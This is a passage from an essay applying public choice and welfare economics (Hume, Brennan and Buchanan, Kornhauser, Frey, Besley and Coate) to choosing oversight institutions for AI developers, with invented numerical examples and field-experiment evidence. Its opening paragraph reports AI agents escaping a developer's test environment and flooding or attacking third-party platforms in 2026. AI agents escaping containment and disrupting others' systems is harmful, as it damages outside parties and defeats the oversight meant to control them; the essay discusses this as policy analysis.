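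Zhang adds that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public expects, but many AI risks do not meet this condition. Users notice when a chatbot gives bad answers, and they can switch to another. They cannot easily see whether its developer has secured the environment in which it tests AI agents, and the victims of an escape may not be customers. OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, both platforms that other people ran. OpenAI may have tried hard to prevent these incidents, but the market pressure that Zhang describes was not enough.

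By Demsetz's standard, Zhang's prediction needs the same scrutiny as the proposals Zhang criticises. He gives sound general advice to policymakers, which is to compare each proposal with the status quo, consider the strengths and weaknesses of both, and count the costs. He also says he is criticising the reasoning behind proposals and does not dispute any specific proposal's conclusion.

### When a comparison can do without a model

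An evaluator does not need to predict behaviour if one institution is better under every plausible prediction. In the invented example, self-governance beats the other two institutions whenever the evaluator values an accident at less than 190, because even perfect checks then cost more than they save. This holds whether developers are careful or careless, and whether verifiers and officials are honest or corrupt. The second evaluator, who values the accident at 100, can therefore choose self-governance without studying anyone's motives. The first evaluator, who values it at 500, still needs to predict behaviour.

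Deciding what counts as "plausible" here takes some judgment. The example leaves out the possibility that developers who expect no inspection will build more dangerous models, which would raise the probability of an accident above 0.12. An evaluator who took this possibility seriously would have to recheck the result.

This kind of result is probably more common for small improvements to an institution than for choices between institutions. For example, a clearer EU definition of "serious incident" might achieve little if companies are hiding incidents, but it would probably do little harm, so the Commission could adopt it without first finding out why companies fail to report incidents.

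The other exception is *ex post* evaluation, which compares institutions using recorded results. Todd and Wolpin (2023) distinguish it from *ex ante* evaluation, which assesses programmes nobody has tried or untried changes to existing ones. *Ex post* evaluation uses actual differences in policy, for example by comparing people with and without a programme, so the evaluator can calculate *W* for each institution directly.

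The difficulty is in using those results to predict what will happen elsewhere or on a larger scale. For *ex ante* evaluation with a behavioural model, Todd and Wolpin emphasise "structural invariance", meaning that the model's basic features stay the same when the policy changes. An evaluator who simply carries a result over to a new setting makes a stronger assumption, that behaviour itself will stay the same.

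Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that past statistical patterns reflect how people responded to past policies, and that people may respond differently once the policy changes. This is now called the Lucas critique. For example, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Some inferred that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation, but the pattern broke down when governments tried this, because people came to expect the inflation and planned for it.

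### What can go wrong when a pilot grows

A trial in Kenyan primary schools shows that a programme's results can depend heavily on who runs it. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied teachers on fixed-term contracts, whom schools could in principle keep or replace according to their performance. Earlier trials in several countries had found that such teachers improved learning at low cost. The researchers randomly assigned 192 schools to three equal groups. One group received contract teachers through the charity World Vision Kenya, another through the government, and the third received none.

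Under the charity, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Under the government, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Differences in the teachers' observable characteristics explained little of the gap. People behaved differently under the government than under the charity, even though the contracts were identical.

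The government was hiring 18,000 contract teachers nationwide while the trial was still running, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues found signs that the dispute made teachers in the government group doubt that their jobs depended on performance. A small charity pilot would not have provoked this resistance, so its results could not have revealed it. The government also made fewer monitoring visits and paid salaries later, and pupils improved less where pay was late.

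The researchers say their explanation is more tentative than the test results. They point out that governments have successfully expanded other programmes that began with charities, such as treatment for parasitic worms. Some versions of the contract worked under the government too, but the ministry did not adopt those versions nationally. The trial therefore shows that an evaluator who had seen only the charity's results would have made a bad forecast, but not that governments run programmes badly in general.

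People may also need time to find a way around a rule. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) describes a scheme to reduce absenteeism among government nurses in India. A charity recorded whether nurses came to work, and the government took steps to punish the worst offenders. At first the scheme was extremely effective, and an evaluator who looked only at the first few months would have recommended it. The local health administration then began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and after eighteen months the scheme had no effect.

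The same trial also shows why the criterion has to measure the right thing. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* reports that no more patients came to the health centres even while more nurses were coming to work. The scheme would have looked like a success if judged by nurse attendance but a failure if judged by patient numbers. Counting completed AI audits could mislead in a similar way if the audits did not change what developers do.

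California's credentialed verifiers may produce some of the first results for AI, but these will be hard to apply to compulsory audits. Developers choose whether to hire a verifier, so those who do may well be the more careful ones. In the invented example, careful developers take precautions even if their verifier would pass anyone, so the scheme scores 69 whether its verifiers are honest or corrupt. An evaluator could therefore see excellent results and learn nothing about *h*. When audits become compulsory in Illinois in 2028, the auditors' clients will also include developers who would rather skip the precautions.

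## The case for assuming that everyone is self-interested

An evaluator who cannot yet measure how honest verifiers and officials will be could assume that none of them will be honest. This approach, called worst-case modelling, involves judging an institution by how it would perform if the people in it were as self-interested as possible. Its supporters know that many people are less selfish than this, but they still think it is the right assumption for choosing rules.

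### Hume's maxim

The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in a 1742 essay on Parliament that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", meaning someone who cares only about his own interest. Hume did not believe that people in general were knaves. He found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact, and he attributed the difference to how reputation works.

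*Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) restates his explanation in modern terms. Someone who cheats a neighbour bears the whole loss of reputation. If the hundred members of a party cheat the public together, each bears only about a hundredth of the blame. People who deal honestly as individuals may therefore behave badly as members of a group. The same could happen in a company where hundreds of employees share responsibility for releasing an unsafe AI model.

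Hume's remedy was to set selfish people against each other. The House of Commons of his day had enough power to take over the whole government, but the king could reward individual members for voting his way. A member gained more from such a reward than from a small share of the power Parliament could seize, so the Commons did not unite to seize it. Hume considered some of this corruption necessary to keep the constitution in balance. A law that pays employees to report their employer's safety violations would work similarly, by setting the employee's interest against the company's.

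### Behavioural symmetry

The leading modern defenders of Hume's maxim were the economists James Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) answered critics of their earlier work, which had modelled governments as trying to raise as much revenue as possible. One reviewer had found "fascist" overtones in their view of human motives.

*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, the book's fourth chapter, defends the assumption on methodological grounds. It calls the self-interested maximiser a "useful fiction" for comparing rules, but admits that the fiction has trouble explaining why people vote in large elections, volunteer to defend their country or pay income tax voluntarily. According to *Asymmetrical, symmetrical and artifactual man*, Buchanan's own view of human nature was more sophisticated than this.

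The case begins with behavioural symmetry, the rule that an analyst must use the same model of motivation for market actors and public officials. If an evaluator assumes that company engineers are greedy and agency inspectors are kind, the agency will look better because of the assumed motives rather than the institution itself. A recent Econlib essay on public choice makes the same point, that the same people with the same goals may reach very different outcomes under different rules.

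Under behavioural symmetry, people can behave differently in different institutions, as long as the institutions' rules explain the difference. A verifier whose client pays her and an inspector on a fixed salary may both want money, but only the verifier loses income by giving the client a failing result. An analyst may not assume at the outset that the inspector cares less about money. Brennan and Buchanan place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to assume this.

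The symmetry rule does not show that people are selfish, as its proponents acknowledge. A model in which everybody cares equally about income and public safety also satisfies it. *Reapplying Behavioral Symmetry* extends the rule from motives to errors of reasoning, so that someone who justifies regulation by citing consumers' mistakes must also allow for mistakes by the experts who regulate. Extending the rule to AI systems would require evidence about whether those systems pursue interests of their own.

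Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, objects that institutions can affect motives as well as behaviour. Some attract particular kinds of people. A monastic order that demands a vow of poverty will not appeal to everyone who might join a different order. An AI agency that pays less than the laboratories might attract people who care more about safety, or people the laboratories would not hire.

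An economist can allow for the possibility that the staff of the agency and of the laboratories may differ by starting with a single population and predicting who will join each institution. The evaluator then uses the same model for the whole population. This is a reasonable version of behavioural symmetry, but it no longer requires the evaluator to treat officials and developers alike.

Kornhauser's other point, that institutions may change what people want after they join, is harder to accommodate. An engineer who spends years investigating accidents may come to care more about safety than when she applied. Brennan and Buchanan set such changes aside because economics explains behaviour by what people give up when they choose, and cannot explain pure changes in preferences. This is a good reason for economists to be modest about what their models cover, but it isn't evidence that preferences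 stay fixed.

### The building contract

Brennan and Buchanan argue that constitutional rules serve the same purpose as a contract with a builder. Before paying a large advance for a house, a woman asks about the builder's reputation and does not hire him if he seems likely to cheat. Even after choosing a builder she trusts, she has a lawyer write the contract as if he were a rogue, because the contract exists for the case in which he turns out to be one. If the aim is to find rules that turn conflict into cooperation, assuming that people will cooperate anyway removes the problem that the rules are meant to solve.

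The analogy is convincing for drafting a contract. A law on private verifiers should specify what happens if one takes a bribe, even if very few ever will. But the customer treats the builder as a rogue only when she drafts the contract. When she chooses a builder, she considers how each one is likely to behave. Choosing among self-governance, a state agency and licensed private verifiers is more like choosing the builder than drafting the contract.

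Brennan and Buchanan accept that the importance of guarding against self-interest depends on how people behave. If people were considerate in all but minor matters, they write, institutions that channel self-interest would matter less and other criteria would matter more. An evaluator therefore needs to know how common self-interest is before she can weigh an institution's resistance to it against its other merits.

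Anyone who designs rules for selfish people also needs to check that the rules work when people are less selfish. Brennan and Buchanan use Adam Smith's example of the butcher, who supplies meat because it pays him to. He may also be kind, but his customers do not depend on his kindness. Kornhauser replies that kindness could cause trouble even here, because if butchers gave meat away or sold it too cheaply, prices would no longer reflect what it cost to supply.

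A more relevant example is a panel of experts deciding a case, which Kornhauser takes from a model by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein. Each expert may want the panel to be right, or may only want his own vote to match the panel's decision. If the experts care only about matching the decision, no set of rules produces the best result. If they care only about the right answer, the best result is possible but so is a worse one, because the experts can settle into more than one pattern of voting. With mixed motives, there are rules under which the best result is the only stable one. An evaluator who assumed that every member of a panel of AI auditors was selfish would therefore reject the panel, even though it might work very well with the auditors who would actually serve on it.

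### Losses that grow faster than misconduct

Brennan and Buchanan also argue for leaning towards the worst case because average behaviour is a poor guide to average harm. They illustrate this with monopolies. Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of a product costs 20 to make. Competing firms would sell 80 units at that price, while a profit-maximising monopolist would charge 60 and sell 40. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the 40 missing units would have been worth 800 more to buyers than they cost to make.

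Suppose that half of all monopolists behave like this and the other half charge only 20 out of public spirit. The average price is 40, and a firm charging that price would sell 60 units and cause a loss of only 200. But the actual average loss is 400, half of 800, so an analyst who studied a monopolist charging the average price would count only half of the harm.

The first units a monopolist withholds are worth little more than they cost to produce, while later ones are worth much more, so doubling the shortfall quadruples the loss. Brennan and Buchanan generalise from this to all institutions that people value for what they provide, arguing that people who behave worse than average do more harm than those who behave better than average do good. Someone comparing institutions should therefore lean towards pessimism, even if she is not risk-averse.

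The same arithmetic applies to officials. Let *d* measure how far an official departs from the public interest, from 0 for someone who serves it fully to 1 for someone who serves only himself. Suppose the loss he causes is 100*d*², and that half of officials have *d* = 0 and half have *d* = 1.

| How the evaluator models officials | Calculation | Predicted loss per official |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is average (*d* = 0.5) | 100 × 0.5² | 25 |
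| Half are public-spirited and half selfish, as they really are | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 | **50** |
| Everyone is selfish (*d* = 1) | 100 × 1² | 100 |

Brennan and Buchanan are right that modelling everyone as average is misleading, since it gives an estimate of half the true loss, but modelling everyone as selfish gives an estimate of double the true loss. If the evaluator uses a single type of official, a *d* of about 0.71 gives the right answer, since 100 × 0.71² is about 50. The argument therefore justifies using a *d* above 0.5 but well below the worst case of 1.

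The difference can change which institution looks best. Suppose the law imposes a fixed delay on every release instead of letting officials judge each AI model. The delay causes the same loss whoever is in office, while officials cause an average loss of 50. If the delay causes a loss of 40, it is the better choice, but an evaluator who models everyone as average would choose officials because she expects them to cause a loss of only 25. If the delay causes a loss of 70, officials are the better choice, but an evaluator who assumes everyone is selfish would choose the delay.

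Worst-case modelling becomes less accurate when selfish officials are rare. If only one in ten is selfish, the average *d* is 0.1, which predicts a loss of 1. The true loss is 10, and assuming universal selfishness still predicts 100. The worst-case evaluator would therefore accept a fixed delay that causes a loss of up to 100 to prevent a loss of 10. Brennan and Buchanan recognise that the assumption is "not innocent" in this respect. In their example, a constitutional ban on budget deficits would stop politicians from overspending, but it might also stop well-meaning ones from steadying the economy.

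An evaluator who knows what share of officials are selfish can calculate the loss for each kind of official and average the losses, as in the second row of the table, so she does not need a fictional official. Brennan and Buchanan could reply that she rarely knows the share, since, like Lucas, they warn that behaviour may change when the rules do. But if she is uncertain, she should try several shares, because her uncertainty does not make a share of 100 percent any more likely.

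The argument also depends on how harm grows. If the loss is simply 100*d*, average behaviour gives the right answer of 50. If the loss grows less than proportionally, the argument reverses. For example, if a laboratory keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) in a room with ten locked doors, any of which a thief could use, leaving one door unlocked causes most of the harm, and leaving the other nine unlocked adds little. With a loss of 100√*d*, average behaviour predicts about 71, while the true loss is still 50. To get the right answer by assuming a single type of official, the evaluator should now set *d* to 0.25, which is more optimistic than the average.

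In AI oversight, a lazy inspector might skip the least important tests first, so small lapses would do little harm. A verifier who wants to keep a client would instead skip the tests that the client is most likely to fail, and these may be the most important ones.

### Whether selfishness spreads

Gresham's law is the observation that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and keep the sound ones. Brennan and Buchanan think bad behaviour drives out good in a similar way. They take the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1642 that even if the wicked are few, decent people must guard against everyone because they cannot tell who is wicked.

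They illustrate this with a game in which a player gains one dollar by cheating if the other player cooperates, but twenty if the other cheats. The invented payoffs below have the same structure. Two AI laboratories, A and B, each choose between finishing their safety tests and releasing a model early. Each cell gives A's gain and then B's, in millions of dollars.

| | B finishes its tests | B releases early |
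|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | 10, 10 | −20, 11 |
| **A releases early** | 11, −20 | 0, 0 |

If both laboratories are selfish, both release early and gain nothing, since an early release pays better whatever the other does. Now suppose the managers of laboratory A care enough about B to value each dollar it receives at ten cents. If they expect B to finish its tests, finishing their own is worth 10 + 1 = 11 to them and releasing early is worth 11 − 2 = 9, so they finish. If they expect B to release early, finishing is worth about −19 and releasing early is worth 0, so they release early.

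When A's managers do not know what kind of laboratory B is, they will finish their tests only if they think B is more than about 90 percent likely to finish its own. Brennan and Buchanan give the same threshold. A small minority of selfish laboratories could therefore lead all the others to act selfishly too. The problem gets worse with more players, partly because people who see a cheat prosper may feel entitled to their own share.

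This is a good argument against relying on goodwill, but an evaluator can accept it without assuming that everyone is selfish. Her prediction depends on whether more or less than 90 percent of laboratories are cooperative, so she has to estimate that share. The threshold depends on the institution. If an agency fined laboratories $10 million for each early release, A's managers would finish their tests if they thought B had at least a 43 percent chance of finishing its own. An institution could also address Hobbes's reason for suspicion directly, by publishing audits that show which laboratories finish their tests.

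Brennan and Buchanan give another reason to expect selfishness in government. If the state auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be someone who planned to exploit it fully. They expect the same of political office, because the people who most want power over others will compete hardest for it.

Kornhauser replies that whether an institution's staff are self-interested depends on how it selects them. A civil service that hires on merit will have a different staff from one in which politicians hand out jobs to supporters. Even markets do not reliably select for selfishness. He cites a model in which firms that maximise profit are certain to fail eventually, while some firms that pursue other aims may survive indefinitely. He also sees little reason to think that working in politics makes people selfish.

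The bidding argument is also hard to reconcile with behavioural symmetry. If government attracts people who want power, officials and company staff will have different motives, which an analyst following the symmetry rule should not assume. The two are compatible only under the weaker version of the rule, in which a single population sorts itself into different jobs. The evaluator then has to find out who takes which job. An AI agency could attract people who want power, people who want to prevent accidents, and people who hope to move to a laboratory later.

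### Explaining behaviour and designing rules

Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, concludes that every existing defence of modelling people as self-interested maximisers in constitutional economics fails. He calls these defences the symmetry, enterprise, increasing costs and crowding out arguments. They correspond respectively to Brennan and Buchanan's arguments about symmetry, contracts, disproportionate losses and the spread of selfishness. He says economists in this tradition are not justified in using the model until someone finds a new defence.

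The examples above support Kogelmann on whether an evaluator should assume that everyone is selfish. The argument about losses still has some value as a warning, because an evaluator who looks only at typical officials may badly underestimate the harm that a few of them can do.

That warning is also why the theory that best explains behaviour may not be the best one for designing institutions. A theory that fits nine inspectors in ten may be good enough to explain how inspectors usually behave, but someone designing an inspectorate cannot ignore the tenth, who may cause most of the harm. Kornhauser does not dispute that the two tasks may need different theories, but he denies that design therefore needs a theory that assumes everyone is self-interested.

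He describes several ways a designer could predict behaviour. She could use the theory that best fits the evidence, the most optimistic theory or the most pessimistic one. She could also average the predictions of several theories, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the correct loss of 50 in the example with equal numbers of public-spirited and selfish officials. Sometimes she needs no theory of motives. A tax analyst, for instance, may predict the effects of a new tax from the effects of earlier ones.

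Kornhauser also points out that self-interest is not the worst case. Malicious people would do more harm, and unpredictable people might too. A selfish employee at an AI company might hide a fault to protect his bonus, while a saboteur would try to create one. Preparing for the worst would mean designing for the saboteur, and few institutions could function if they treated every employee as a potential saboteur.

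Kornhauser notes that Brennan later gave up the position he had defended with Buchanan. Other economists have looked for a compromise. Besley, for example, keeps a welfare criterion but adds political incentives to the analysis.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

Suppose an evaluator assumes everyone is selfish and concludes that the law should leave AI regulators very little discretion. Selfish legislators would have to pass that law, and selfish judges and officials would have to enforce it. Farrant and Paganelli think Buchanan never solved this problem.

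They recount that Buchanan asked Richard Musgrave, an economist who had more confidence in government, whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody. Musgrave said he would not, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Buchanan's muzzle stands for constitutional limits on government, but these limits, unlike a muzzle, work only if people enforce them.

Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Buchanan relies on public-spirited people as much as Musgrave does, but at an earlier stage. Musgrave needs them to run the government, while Buchanan needs them to write and uphold the constitution. Buchanan came close to admitting this. He wrote that citizens need a "constitutional attitude", and he and Brennan hoped for a new "civic religion" that would make people more sceptical of politics.

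On their reading, Hume avoids the problem because he thought the British constitution had grown out of centuries of bargaining among rivals who each wanted power, without anybody designing it. A constitution written by one person would leave that person's selfishness unchecked, and Hume cited Oliver Cromwell as an example. Rules that emerge from conflict among many selfish people are more likely to withstand selfishness.

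This position is more consistent than Buchanan's, but it offers little guidance to a legislature that has to write an AI law now rather than wait centuries for one to develop. Legislators can borrow part of Hume's solution by giving enforcement powers to people with opposed interests. For example, they could let victims of AI incidents sue as well as letting an agency impose fines, so that a captured agency could not fully protect a developer.

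Farrant and Paganelli's criticism also applies to people who trust regulators. Anyone who recommends compulsory audits needs to explain why legislators would pass a strict version and keep it. In Illinois, for example, developers have until 2028 to lobby for changes to the audit requirement.

### Crowding out

Frey (1997) argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that rules guarding against selfish people can make people more selfish. He calls this crowding out, in which rules or incentives that presume selfishness weaken public-spirited motives. The argument so far has assumed that such rules may be wasteful but don't have this effect. Frey still thinks a constitution must be strict enough to deter people who would exploit it, but he wants it to convey trust in citizens and politicians too. He also thinks referendums and citizens' initiatives would encourage civic virtue.

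Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, describe two psychological mechanisms by which rules can weaken motivation. When people feel that someone else is controlling what they do, they rely less on their own reasons for doing it. They also lose motivation when a rule is written without regard for the good motives they already had. A safety engineer who used to report every odd result might begin to report only what the law requires, because the law is written as if she would otherwise hide things. A rule can instead strengthen motivation if people experience it as support, which is more likely if they helped to make it.

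Crowding out is a direct objection to the argument from disproportionate losses. That argument assumes that the number of selfish officials is fixed and that safeguards can limit the damage they do. If safeguards make more officials selfish, they may help to bring about the worst case they were designed for.

Frey and colleagues support their view with data on tax evasion in the 26 Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after adjusting for factors such as income, tax rates and the number of audits. In cantons that relied on elected representatives, it was about 4 points above the average. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically clear effect.

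These results are consistent with the theory, but they test it only indirectly. They compare degrees of participation rather than distrust, and cantons with a tradition of direct democracy may differ in other ways that affect honesty. Experiments can better control for such differences, because the researcher decides who faces the incentive.

### The day-care fine and other experiments

In the best-known experiment on crowding out, six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who picked up their children late (Bowles, 2008, *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”*). Parents responded by arriving late twice as often. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but parents kept arriving late just as often.

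Bowles thinks that the fine weakened the parents' sense of obligation to the teachers and led them to see lateness as something they could buy. He allows for other interpretations, including one that involves no loss of virtue. Before the fine, some parents may have feared that a centre would expel a child whose parents were often late. They would have inferred from a modest fine that nothing so serious was going to happen. Entirely selfish parents would then also have come later, and they would have kept coming late after the fine ended because they remembered what they had learned from it.

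An experiment in rural Colombia is harder to explain this way. Participants, who depended on local forests for their living, played a game in which each chose how much to take from a shared resource. Each person earned most by taking a lot, but the group earned most if everyone took little. In the first eight rounds, people took an amount about midway between the selfish level and the best level for the group.

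The researchers then changed the rules. Some groups could talk but not make binding promises, and their members took less than before. Other groups could not talk but faced inspections and fines for taking too much. The inspected groups came close to the best level at first, but their restraint soon faded. In the last three rounds they behaved almost entirely selfishly, giving up only a fifth as much income to protect the "forest" as the groups that could talk.

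The expected fine was too small to make a selfish person take the best amount, but it made heavy use less profitable, so selfish players should have taken less. Participants came closer to selfish behaviour with the fine than without it, as crowding out predicts.

Bowles reviews 41 experiments and finds that incentives commonly affect moral motives, rather than simply adding to them as economists often assume. If they simply added, a fine would give people a further reason to do what they already thought was right. In a few experiments, incentives strengthened moral motives, but in most they weakened them. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), an earlier survey, also found evidence for both effects.

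Even an incentive that works can do damage that lasts after it is removed. In one experiment that Bowles reviews, an incentive was very effective at getting people to contribute to a common fund. When those people later played without it, they contributed 26 percent less than people who had never faced it. This suggests that an AI regulator that drops a strict reporting rule might receive fewer reports than if the rule had never existed.

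Bowles also describes research that points the opposite way. He and his colleagues ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. People from societies with more experience of markets made more generous offers to anonymous partners and were more willing to lose money by rejecting an unfair offer. Markets reward self-interest, but Bowles suggests that trading with strangers also rewards fair dealing, and that people copy those who succeed at it.

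None of these participants was a regulator, an auditor or an AI company, and companies may have less virtue to lose than parents do. The evidence is most relevant to individuals whose judgment an oversight institution depends on, such as an engineer deciding whether to mention an odd result or an inspector deciding whether to look further.

### Whether strict rules can encourage virtue

Defenders of strict constitutions reply to Frey that politics makes people behave like knaves whatever the constitution. For example, a politician who wants to stay in office may support a policy she knows is harmful because voters mistakenly believe in it. If they are right, it is unfair to blame strict rules for every selfish politician who works under them, because there would be selfish politicians under a trusting constitution too.

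They also make the bolder claim that strict rules cultivate virtue better than trusting ones. An official who has to publish her reasons and decline gifts for ten years may, through habit, come to see this as the proper way to do her job. Strict rules could also keep honest officials from losing out to dishonest colleagues, much as the fine in the laboratory example made it easier for A's managers to finish their tests. Brennan and Buchanan made a similar point when they called altruistic motives "delicate flowers" that may need institutions that do not depend on them.

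Frey and the defenders agree that strict rules can restrain people while someone is watching, so records of compliance cannot show which side is right. The useful evidence is how people behave when nobody is checking. If Frey is right, officials who have spent years under strict rules should then behave worse than similar officials who worked under looser ones, whereas the defenders would expect them to behave better. The comparison would work only if the officials had not chosen which rules to work under, since honest people might prefer one kind of institution.

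An evaluator also needs to know how large the effect is. Suppose again that half of officials are selfish and that each selfish official causes a loss of 100, so the average loss per official is 50. Ignoring running costs, a safeguard that reduces the loss from each selfish official to 60 is worth having unless it raises the selfish share above 83 percent. If it reduces the loss only to 90, it does more harm than good once the selfish share passes 56 percent. Crowding out is therefore a bigger danger for weak safeguards than for strong ones. The fines in Haifa and Colombia were both weak, since they left people with good reason to keep doing what the fines were meant to prevent.

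Illinois may soon provide some evidence about AI developers, because its incident-reporting duty takes effect in January 2027. Researchers could count how often developers disclose incidents too minor for the duty to cover, before and after that date. If these disclosures fell but the incidents had not become rarer, that would suggest the duty had crowded out voluntary disclosure. To check whether the incidents had become rarer, researchers would need a count that does not come from the developers, such as reports from the platforms that their AI agents disrupt.

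## Welfare economics with political incentives included

An evaluator can keep a welfare criterion and still assume that politicians and officials have interests of their own. Besley takes this approach in *Political Economy and Public Finance*, applying the usual tests of efficiency and welfare to political processes instead of policies. He also thinks economists often exaggerate the conflict between welfare economics and public choice, since each needs the other.

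### How a new policy can change old ones

Suppose a welfare economist recommends compulsory audits for AI developers, at the level of strictness that is best by her criterion. A public choice critic replies that a legislature will decide the strictness and may not choose her level. The standard response is to predict the level the legislature will choose and recommend audits only if they are worth having at that level. This can weaken the case for audits but cannot strengthen it, since the legislature's version can at best be as good as hers.

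Besley and Coate (1997), in *Analyzing the case for government intervention in a representative democracy*, point out that the standard reply assumes existing policies stay the same. A new policy may change which existing policies voters support, so the evaluator has to predict those changes too.

In this invented example, voters fall into three equally large groups. Users want new AI models quickly, patients fear attacks on their hospitals, and moderates care about both. The law already makes every new model wait six months before release. The table shows each group's welfare.

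| Policy | Users | Moderates | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Neither | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Delay and audits | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Audits only | 7 | 6 | 4 | **17** |

Without audits, moderates and patients outvote users and keep the delay. If the economist assumes that the delay will stay, she rejects audits, because adding them reduces the total from 15 to 14. But once audits exist, moderates are better off without the delay, so they join users in repealing it and the total rises to 17. The audits are worth having only because they lead to the delay's repeal.

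Besley and Coate (1999), in *The Public Critique of Welfare Economics*, conclude that such spillovers may justify interventions that the welfare economic approach would reject. Besley and Coate (2003), in *On the Public Choice Critique of Welfare Economics*, add that even a policy with no obvious welfare rationale can help by changing voter coalitions.

Spillovers can also do harm. Suppose the auditors miss the faults that endanger hospitals, so that patients get 0 instead of 4 when audits replace the delay. Users and moderates still repeal the delay, and the total falls to 13. They would vote for audits even if they foresaw this, because both groups gain.

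Besley and Coate show that including politics in a model need not weaken the case for intervention, but they don't show how often it strengthens it. Supporters could make almost any bill look good by imagining a convenient spillover, so an evaluator who relies on one should say which voters or legislators will change sides and why. A spillover is easier to predict when it is part of the bill, as with the FRONTIER Act's bar on new obligations like those in Illinois.

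### Two definitions of political failure

Besley and Coate (1995), in *Efficient Policy Choice in a Representative Democracy*, complain that public choice writers use the term "political failure" widely but rarely define it. They propose a definition that matches the usual one for market failure, under which politics fails if some other feasible outcome would be better for everyone than the one it produces.

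An older definition comes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who thought government intervention legitimate only if it improved on having no intervention. Politics fails by this definition if it leaves anyone worse off than they would be without intervention.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have a welfare level of 10 without intervention, and that intervention allows any division of 30 between them.

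| Outcome (Ana, Ben) | Wicksell's test | Efficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| (22, 8) | Fails | Passes |
| (12, 12) | Passes | Fails |
| (15, 15) | Passes | Passes |

At (22, 8), Ben has lost 2, so the outcome fails Wicksell's test. It is efficient because the two shares add up to 30, so Ben cannot get more unless Ana gets less. At (12, 12), both have gained, but 6 is wasted, and both would be better off at (15, 15).

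Like Buchanan's agreement standard, Wicksell's test depends on the starting point, so (22, 8) would pass if Ben had started with 7. The efficiency test depends on which policies are available. If the government could not transfer welfare between Ana and Ben and could choose only among the status quo, (22, 8) and (12, 12), then (12, 12) would be efficient, because no feasible outcome would be better for both. Besley and Coate argue that politicians should be judged by what they could achieve with the policies available to them. An evaluator who condemns an AI agency for falling short of a policy that no law allows it to use commits a version of the nirvana fallacy.

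The distinction matters for public choice because a selfish government can be efficient. Suppose a ruler must leave Ana and Ben 9 each to prevent a revolt. He wants intervention to produce the full 30 because he keeps the remaining 12. Ana and Ben are worse off than without him, so he fails Wicksell's test, but he wastes nothing. Besley makes this point about Brennan and Buchanan's model of a revenue-hungry government, which has no reason to extract money wastefully. To show that politics is inefficient, a critic needs to find a specific source of waste as well as a selfish official.

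Lobbying can be one such source, because a campaign uses up the time of people who could be doing something else, whereas a cash bribe only moves money from one person to another. Politicians may also choose wasteful ways of granting favours to hide them from voters. For example, a regulator who wanted to help one AI company might invent a complicated test that only that company could easily pass, because voters would notice a subsidy.

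Besley and Coate show that elections can lead a government to refuse even a free improvement. These invented figures satisfy the conditions of one of their examples. Half of all workers earn 20 and half earn 10. A free training programme would raise pay from 10 to 17 for a fifth of all workers, all of them low earners. The current leader is a low earner whom the programme would not help.

Without the programme, high and low earners have equal numbers of votes at the next election. If the low earners win, they share all income equally and everyone gets 15. If the high earners win, nobody shares and the leader gets 10. Her expected income is therefore 12.5. With the programme, the newly trained workers earn 17, which is more than the new average of 16.4, so they vote with the high earners against sharing. The leader then gets 10, so she refuses the programme. This is a political failure on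 Besley and Coate's definition, since the programme would make it possible for everyone to be better off.

A government might likewise refuse to set up a cheap public register of AI incidents if it expected the register to win votes for its opponents.

### Good and bad officials

Public choice economists in Buchanan's tradition try to improve politics through better rules rather than better people. Besley, in *Principled Agents?*, asks what incentives would lead politicians and public servants to act in the public interest. He assumes that only some of them are willing to serve the public for its own sake, so an institution has to select those people as well as discipline the rest.

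These two aims can conflict. LSE's *Political Agency and Public Finance* presents a model by Besley and Michael Smart in which voters cannot tell good politicians from bad ones. Voters see government spending and services, but not what the services cost. When costs are low, a bad politician can pretend they are high and keep the difference. He then looks like a good politician facing high costs and may win re-election, whereas if he takes everything he can, voters recognise him and remove him.

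An invented example shows what is at stake. An AI agency appoints an inspector for a year and may reappoint her for a second and final year. A good inspector does no harm. A bad inspector does harm of 10 in a year when she does as she likes, or 4 if she holds back enough to look good. If she holds back in the first year, the agency reappoints her, and she does harm of 14 over the two years. If she doesn't, she does harm of 10 and the agency replaces her with someone from the same pool of candidates. When a share *g* of candidates are good, the expected harm over the two years is:

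10 + 10(1 − *g*) = 20 − 10*g*

This is less than 14 if *g* is above 0.6. It is better for a bad inspector to reveal herself early when most candidates are good, because her replacement will probably be an improvement, and to hold back when good candidates are scarce.

Besley and Smart find a similar pattern in limits on government. A cap on taxes reduces what a bad politician can steal, but it also makes him more inclined to behave well in his first term so that he can stay in office. The cap benefits voters if good politicians are rare enough, but if they are common, the harm from re-electing more bad politicians may outweigh the benefit.

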